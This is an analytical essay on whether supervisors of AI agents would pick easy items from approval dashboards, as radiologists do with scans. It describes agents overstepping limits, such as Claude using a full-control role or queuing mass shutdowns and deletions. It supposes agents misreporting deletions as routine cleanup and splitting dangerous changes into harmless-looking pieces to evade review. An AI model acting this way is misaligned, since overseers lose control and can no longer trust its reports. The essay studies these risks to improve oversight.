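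That may be too optimistic. Radiologists who use the platform every day could learn to wait until someone else has read the expedited scans and the good ones come back. Those paid by the scan could log off when the list looks unattractive, which would leave fewer people to read anything. Hospitals might respond by marking more scans as expedited to get them read sooner.

Another measure is to raise a case's priority the longer it waits. Imaging Technology News' *Roper Radiologists PA Adapted an Interactive, Dynamic Worklist* describes software that does this for unread scans. Roper Radiologists reported better efficiency soon after installing it in 2017, but this is a trade-press account with no comparison group.

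Bergey's experience shows that moving a scan to the top doesn't make anyone open it, so promotion works best when someone has to take the top item. Promotion could also encourage people to leave hard scans alone if they expect the software to give old ones to a colleague eventually. If opening a scan and putting it back resets its age, a radiologist could keep it from ever reaching the top, so the software should measure age from the scan's arrival.

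Crediting reviewers for effort rather than the number of cases addresses the financial reason for picking easy ones. Bergey's practice credits radiologists in minutes, based on software estimates of each scan's complexity.

If the credit depends on how long a radiologist actually takes, she can earn more by reading slowly. If it depends on a predicted time, she can look for scans that will take less time than the software expects, much as radiologists do with RVUs. Better predictions would leave her less to gain from this.

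Showing only the next few items limits both the choice and the time spent searching, but it doesn't guarantee that every item gets done soon. Suppose the screen shows the three oldest scans and a radiologist always takes the easiest. Two hard scans will soon fill two of the places, and easy scans will pass through the third. If a third hard scan arrives, she has to read the easiest of the three. She never has more than two skipped scans at a time, but the hardest may wait until nothing else is left. A rule that she must take any scan older than, say, two hours would fix this.

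Showing one scan at a time removes the choice. Bergey recommends something close to this, with software sending each scan to the best available person during the day. A radiologist can still stall on the current scan to avoid the next one, particularly if the software gives more work to whoever seems free. Chan found the same weakness when nurses assigned the work.

### Letting AI set the order

Sridharan and colleagues compared reading chest X-rays in an AI-set order with reading them in order of arrival in a study in Singapore. Radiologists had to follow the order in both sessions, so the study can't show what happens when they lose the freedom to choose their next case.

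The software sorted X-rays into four levels of urgency. The median times from the start of a session to a finished report for the highest and lowest levels were:

| Urgency | Order of arrival | AI order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Critical | 563 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Normal | 672 minutes | 64 minutes |

AI also drafted reports in the second session, so the gap between critical and normal X-rays shows the effect of the new order more clearly than the overall drop does. Critical X-rays took less than a third as long as normal ones under the AI order, but the two didn't differ significantly under order of arrival. Only 28 X-rays were critical, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

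Errors in the software's findings can put patients in the wrong order. Radiologists removed at least one AI finding from 47 percent of the X-rays, so some patients may have moved up the list because of a problem they didn't have. Missing a real problem is more dangerous. Sridharan and colleagues note that departments with fewer radiologists may choose to postpone X-rays that the software marks as normal. If the software missed a collapsed lung, that patient would then be among the last to get a report.

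## Whether agent-approval dashboards would invite the same picking

People who supervise several AI agents at once already work from lists that resemble a radiologist's worklist. Product documentation describes what these lists show, and Anthropic has published data on how people respond to agents' requests.

### What the screens show

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run many tasks in the background and list them on one screen. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, tasks that have an open pull request or need an answer appear above those still running. Each row shows the task's name, a one-line summary and how long ago the task began. Users can open any row, pin it to the top, move it within its group, or filter the list to show only the tasks waiting for them. They can also preview a waiting task to see its exact question and how long it has been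 waiting, and answer it there.

Software teams use GitHub Issues to track bugs and requests, and agents can now label, assign and close these issues. In a feature that has been in public preview since July, the agent rates its confidence in each change as high, medium or low and gives a reason (GitHub, 2026). High-confidence changes take effect automatically. The others wait on the issue for a person to accept or decline, one by one or all together. GitHub calls the feature a convenience, not a security control, because an agent with permission to change issues can still do so directly.

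Security teams use a similar list in Microsoft Defender, which investigates possible attacks automatically and proposes responses such as quarantining a file. According to Microsoft's *The Action center*, users can sort the pending actions by any column, filter them, and approve several of the same type at once.

### How people answer agents' requests

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, so that rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users look harder at some things than others. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

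Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. Partway through each tester's session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Testers blocked it 13.6 percent of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

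The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session compares different people. Unless the timing was random, some of the decline could reflect fast clickers reaching 50 requests sooner. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was moving users away from manual approval, so it had an interest in the comparison. Still, 13.6 percent is so low that these problems probably don't fully explain it.

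### The argument in six premises

Anthropic's data show whether people approve a request, not which one they open first. The argument that supervisors would pick easy items, and that this would do harm, has six premises:

1. Waiting items differ widely in the effort they take.
2. The supervisor can tell which ones are easy before opening them.
3. The supervisor may choose the next item.
4. Supervisors get credit for the number of items they clear.
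5. Skipped items wait or lapse.
6. The hard items carry most of the risk.

### Long and short items on one list

The items in Claude Code's list vary in how much effort they take. One row may be a request to run a single command, while another links to a finished pull request. A user can approve a command in seconds, but the developers whom Gullstrand Heander and colleagues observed spent up to 75 minutes on a code review. On GitHub Issues, most of the changes awaiting approval are small, such as a new label, so choosing one over another saves little time.

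However, software makers are removing routine requests from the approval list. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which an automated check decides whether each action is safe instead of asking the user, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Claude Code goes back to asking after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so the requests that still reach a person are probably harder than average. Scheduled tasks in OpenAI's Codex, another programming agent, run without asking for approval if the organization's policy allows it, according to OpenAI's *Automations*. Codex puts runs with findings in an inbox and archives the rest.

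Users also remove requests from the list, whereas an emergency physician can't stop patients with sprained ankles from arriving. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point skipped permission requests altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

A supervisor can't pick an easy item from a list that contains only hard ones. But then no person sees some dangerous requests, such as the 11 percent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automated check let through.

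### Summaries written by agents

A radiologist may have to open a scan to learn how hard it is. In Claude Code's list, a small language model writes a summary for each row, and the row for a waiting task shows the question the agent needs answered. In Anthropic's sample screen, an agent building a video game asks whether a character should double jump or climb walls, and the user can see at once that answering won't take long.

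Other clues are harder to see. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* tells users to open a session to check its progress, its length and how much text the model has processed.

In Claude Code's list, the age on each row is measured from the start of the task, not from when it began waiting for an answer. Suppose one task began four hours ago and has been waiting for a minute, while another began an hour ago and has been waiting for 50 minutes. A user who goes by the listed ages will answer the four-hour task first. The user has to preview both tasks to find out which has waited longer.

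On GitHub Issues, the agent that proposes a change also rates its own confidence in it and supplies the reason. Medicine has no close equivalent, since in an emergency department a nurse assesses the patient before a doctor chooses. Google's size labels for code changes came from counting lines. The agent's rating also doesn't measure effort, since a person may take five seconds to settle a label the agent was unsure about.

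If an agent describes deleting a customer database as cleaning up old test data, the request will sound easy, so the supervisor will probably open it early and read it quickly. Developers who train agents to get fast approvals might unintentionally teach them to write misleading summaries like this one.

### Whose list it is

Claude Code's screen lists a user's own background tasks, so nobody else will deal with one the user skips. The user could still favor easy tasks, as the radiologists at the outsourcing firm did.

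Reviewers are more tempted to pick easy cases from a shared pool, and some products have one. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, gathers pending actions from all of a customer's agents in one inbox. Everyone with editing rights can review the actions of agents it calls Claws, while each user sees only their own for agents it calls Assistants. Members of a security team also share Microsoft Defender's list.

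Supervisors can ask an agent to simplify its work, an option doctors don't have with a patient's condition. In LangChain's product, a person who rejects an action can tell the agent what to change. A supervisor who doesn't want to read a long code change could reject it and ask for something simpler. That may be good advice, since a simpler change is easier to check, but it also removes the original change from the list without anyone having read it.

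The agent might also split a change that would take ten minutes to review into twenty pieces that take half a minute each. Each piece would look easy, but the combination could be dangerous. For example, one piece could give a program access to customer records and another could let it send files outside the company. A reviewer who saw these pieces hours apart, among other quick requests, might approve both.

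### Credit for cleared items

The premise that reviewers benefit from clearing more requests has the least support here. American radiologists earn credit for each scan, but a developer who runs her own agents has no obvious reason to care how many requests she clears. She wants working software, and a hard request may be what is holding it up.

Claude Code shows how many agents are waiting, and answering a trivial question lowers that number as much as answering a difficult one. People who simply like a shorter list, as some of Kagan's participants may have, could therefore choose the easy questions first.

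Credit would matter more to someone whose whole job is supervising agents. A target for approvals per hour would give that person much the same incentive that a radiologist paid by the scan has. Companies already measure the output of agents in similar terms. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25 percent more pull requests, a figure that counts large and small pull requests equally.

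### What happens to a skipped item

If a background task in Claude Code needs an answer and the user skips it, that task sits idle until the user responds, while the user's other tasks continue. In Microsoft Defender, proposed actions on suspicious email time out after a week without approval. If a timed-out action would have deleted a malicious message, that message stays in people's inboxes.

Some requests are never listed for a reviewer to choose from. When developers run Claude Code from a script, by default it refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has allowed it in advance.

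Skipping an agent's request to delete a database is less dangerous than skipping a patient who may get sicker, because the database stays intact until someone approves the request. Delay is more dangerous when the pending action would prevent harm, as with the malicious email, or when the agent has already acted and the person is checking its work. An agent that keeps working while it waits may also spend hours building on an assumption that the supervisor would have rejected.

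Approving an easy request can also bring the next one sooner, whereas a doctor who treats a sprained ankle doesn't get the same patient back a minute later. Suppose three agents each work for one minute and then need an approval that takes half a minute. By the time the supervisor has approved all three, the first is ready again. If a fourth agent asks a question that takes ten minutes to answer, a supervisor who always takes the short requests will never get to it, even though few requests are waiting.

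### Where the risk lies

Agents can do serious damage through requests that look easy. Anthropic describes cases inside the company where auto mode blocked actions that a tired user might have approved with a keypress. In one, Claude was setting up read-only access to billing information and tried to use a role with full control of the account. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

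If the worst requests look routine, the main problem is careless reading, because a reviewer who took requests in order of arrival could approve them just as quickly.

Picking easy items matters more when the items that take longest to check are also the most dangerous. Suppose a supervisor has 30 minutes to check 40 items. Thirty-four take half a minute each and six take ten minutes each, so checking them all would take 77 minutes. The six hard items carry 90 percent of the risk, or 15 percent each, and the easy ones share the other 10 percent.

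A supervisor who starts with the easy items finishes all 34 in 17 minutes and has time for one hard one, with 3 minutes left over. One who starts with the hard items finishes three and nothing else:

| Order | Items cleared | Hard items cleared | Share of risk reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy-first | 35 | 1 | 25% |
| Random order, on average | about 16 | about 2 | about 33% |
| Hard-first | 3 | 3 | 45% |

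The easy-first supervisor would appear to do almost twelve times as much work as the hard-first one on a dashboard that counted items, even though the hard-first supervisor reviewed nearly twice as much of the risk.

Which order covers more of the risk depends on the share held by the hard items. If that share is h, starting with the easy items covers 1 − h + h/6 of the risk and starting with the hard ones covers h/2, so hard-first covers more only when h is above 75 percent. If the hard items held half the risk, easy-first would cover 58 percent of it and hard-first 25 percent. An organization would therefore need to know roughly where its risk lies before telling people to start with the hard items.

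The example assumes that a reviewer catches problems equally well throughout the half hour, but Anthropic's results suggest otherwise. The easy-first supervisor reaches a hard item only after 34 quick decisions and may then read it less carefully. Picking easy items first does less harm, though, when every pending action stays blocked until someone approves it. The five hard items left over would then only cause delay, unless the supervisor approved them unread at the end of the day.

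### Operators with too much to do

Pilots and other operators of automated systems sometimes face several urgent tasks but can do only one at a time. In *Discrete task switching in overload*, Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015) proposed a model of what they do next. In their model, the operator first either stays with the current task or leaves it. An operator who leaves is more likely to switch to a waiting task that is easy, interesting, important or salient (attention-grabbing, like an alarm).

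In combined results from 31 experiments, people stayed with what they were doing about 60 percent of the time. In 11 experiments that allowed a comparison, they preferred the easier task 63 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. But these data mostly concern choices on a timescale of a second or less, and many of the experiments didn't truly overload anyone.

A preference of 63 to 37 is also much weaker than strict easy-first ordering. A person with that preference is about 1.7 times as likely to choose a particular easy item as a particular hard one. In the 40-item example, a supervisor who picked this way would review about 32 percent of the risk on average, compared with 33 percent in random order. Picking would do much harm there only if supervisors preferred easy items far more strongly than people did in these experiments.

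Several later experiments used a NASA simulation with four tasks, including tracking a target and managing resources. Zabala (2020), in *Validating the STOM Model Using MATB II and Eye-tracking*, recorded where participants looked as well as what they did. Difficulty influenced which tasks they switched to, but priority didn't. Zabala suggests that priority may instead affect how long people stay with a task.

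In an earlier experiment that Zabala describes, Gutzwiller and Sitzman told participants either to prioritize one task or to treat all four equally. The instructions did not change how participants switched between tasks or how long they spent on each, a result that researchers have called priority neglect. If supervisors behave the same way, marking a request "high risk" may not get it opened sooner.

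Other research suggests that these dashboards may not invite the same picking. In one experiment in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, people given tasks of varying length put too much weight on importance and neglected urgency and length. Jansen, van Egmond and de Ridder (2016), in *Task Prioritization in Dual-Tasking*, found that priority instructions could override people's preferences, but only after more exposure to the tasks. A supervisor who uses the same dashboard every day may therefore follow priority labels better than a participant in a short experiment.

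*Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, by Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues, reports the test that most resembles supervising agents. Students managed a simulated spacecraft's air supply while operating a robotic arm, either by hand or by supervising its autopilot. On the last trial, the software that helped diagnose faults in the air system failed without warning. The autopilot group spent 83 percent of the time during a fault looking at the air system, up from 73 percent on the previous trial.

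The model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in attention across eight conditions. This fit is less impressive because the researchers decided whether difficulty should raise or lower predicted attention only after seeing the data. They had expected difficulty to deter people, but participants spent more time on hard tasks.

One explanation is that difficulty discourages people from starting a task but keeps them working on it once they start. Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues also distinguish these effects in *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (2016). If this explanation is right, a dashboard could get hard items reviewed by opening one automatically at the start of a session. But people in Gneezy and colleagues' experiment seemed to leave a hard puzzle too readily when they had another to turn to, so some supervisors might go straight back to the list.

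The argument that supervisors would pick easy items from an approval dashboard is based on laboratory tasks and on other professions with similar lists. Neither these experiments nor Anthropic's study recorded which waiting item a person chose on a real dashboard.

### What a dashboard should record

Existing products record some of the data such a study would need. GitHub keeps the reason for each change an agent makes on an issue, and its business customers can search for agent sessions that are waiting for a user or have timed out, according to GitHub's *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* (2026). But a list of past decisions can reveal picking only if it also shows which other cases the reviewer could have chosen.

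Each time someone opens an item, the dashboard should therefore save a copy of the list, including the order of the rows, the summaries, when each item began waiting, and whether its agent had stopped. The copy should also include an estimate of each item's length and risk, made before anyone opened it. Using the actual review time instead would be misleading, because a long item that someone skimmed would look easy.

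The dashboard should record when a person opens an item and closes it without deciding, since that may be the clearest sign of avoidance. It should keep rejections, requests for changes, bulk approvals and lapsed items separate from ordinary approvals. If an agent splits an item, each piece should link to the original and keep its starting time.

An analyst could compare each chosen item with the others waiting at the same moment, as KC and colleagues did with patients. The analyst should compare only items of similar risk whose agents are in the same state, because answering a stopped agent first may be good judgment. A supervisor who favors easy items will choose them more often than random selection would. Hard items will also wait longer when easier ones arrive after them.

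Detecting a preference for easy items wouldn't take much data if it were as strong as in the overload experiments. An analyst would need about 115 independent choices between one easy and one hard item to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 63 percent preference from an even split.

Supervisors may also choose whatever is at the top, so the dashboard could sometimes shuffle items of similar risk and waiting time. If supervisors still favored the easy items, screen position couldn't be the reason. A second person should then recheck a random sample of approved items, including easy-looking ones, because the log records how quickly someone decided but not whether the decision was correct.

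### Which order suits which list

Different orders make sense depending on which premises hold for a particular dashboard:

| Premise that holds | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Items differ in effort, but mistakes are about equally serious | Shortest first, with a limit on how long anything waits |
| The supervisor sees only the agent's own description | Rank by facts the software can check, such as whether an action can be undone |
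| Several people may choose from one list | Assign each item to a person as it arrives |
| Skipped items lapse | Earliest deadline first, if letting an item lapse would do harm |
| Hard items carry most of the risk | Most risk per minute of review first |

Answering the shortest requests first is easier to justify on an agent-approval dashboard than in a hospital if each agent stops until it gets an answer. A reviewer who gives ten half-minute answers puts ten agents back to work in five minutes. A limit on how long any request can wait keeps an agent with a ten-minute question from sitting idle all day.

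Ranking by risk per minute is the c-mu rule with risk in place of the cost of delay. The ranking is only as good as the risk estimates. If an organization took those estimates from the agents' own confidence ratings, the agents would decide how soon a person checks their work.

Reordering requests does little about dangerous ones that look easy. Software can instead keep actions that are hard to undo out of bulk approval and show them separately, preferably before the supervisor has clicked through 50 others. Reordering also doesn't help much if supervisors get credit for each item they clear, because they can still rush through the hard ones or send them back unread.
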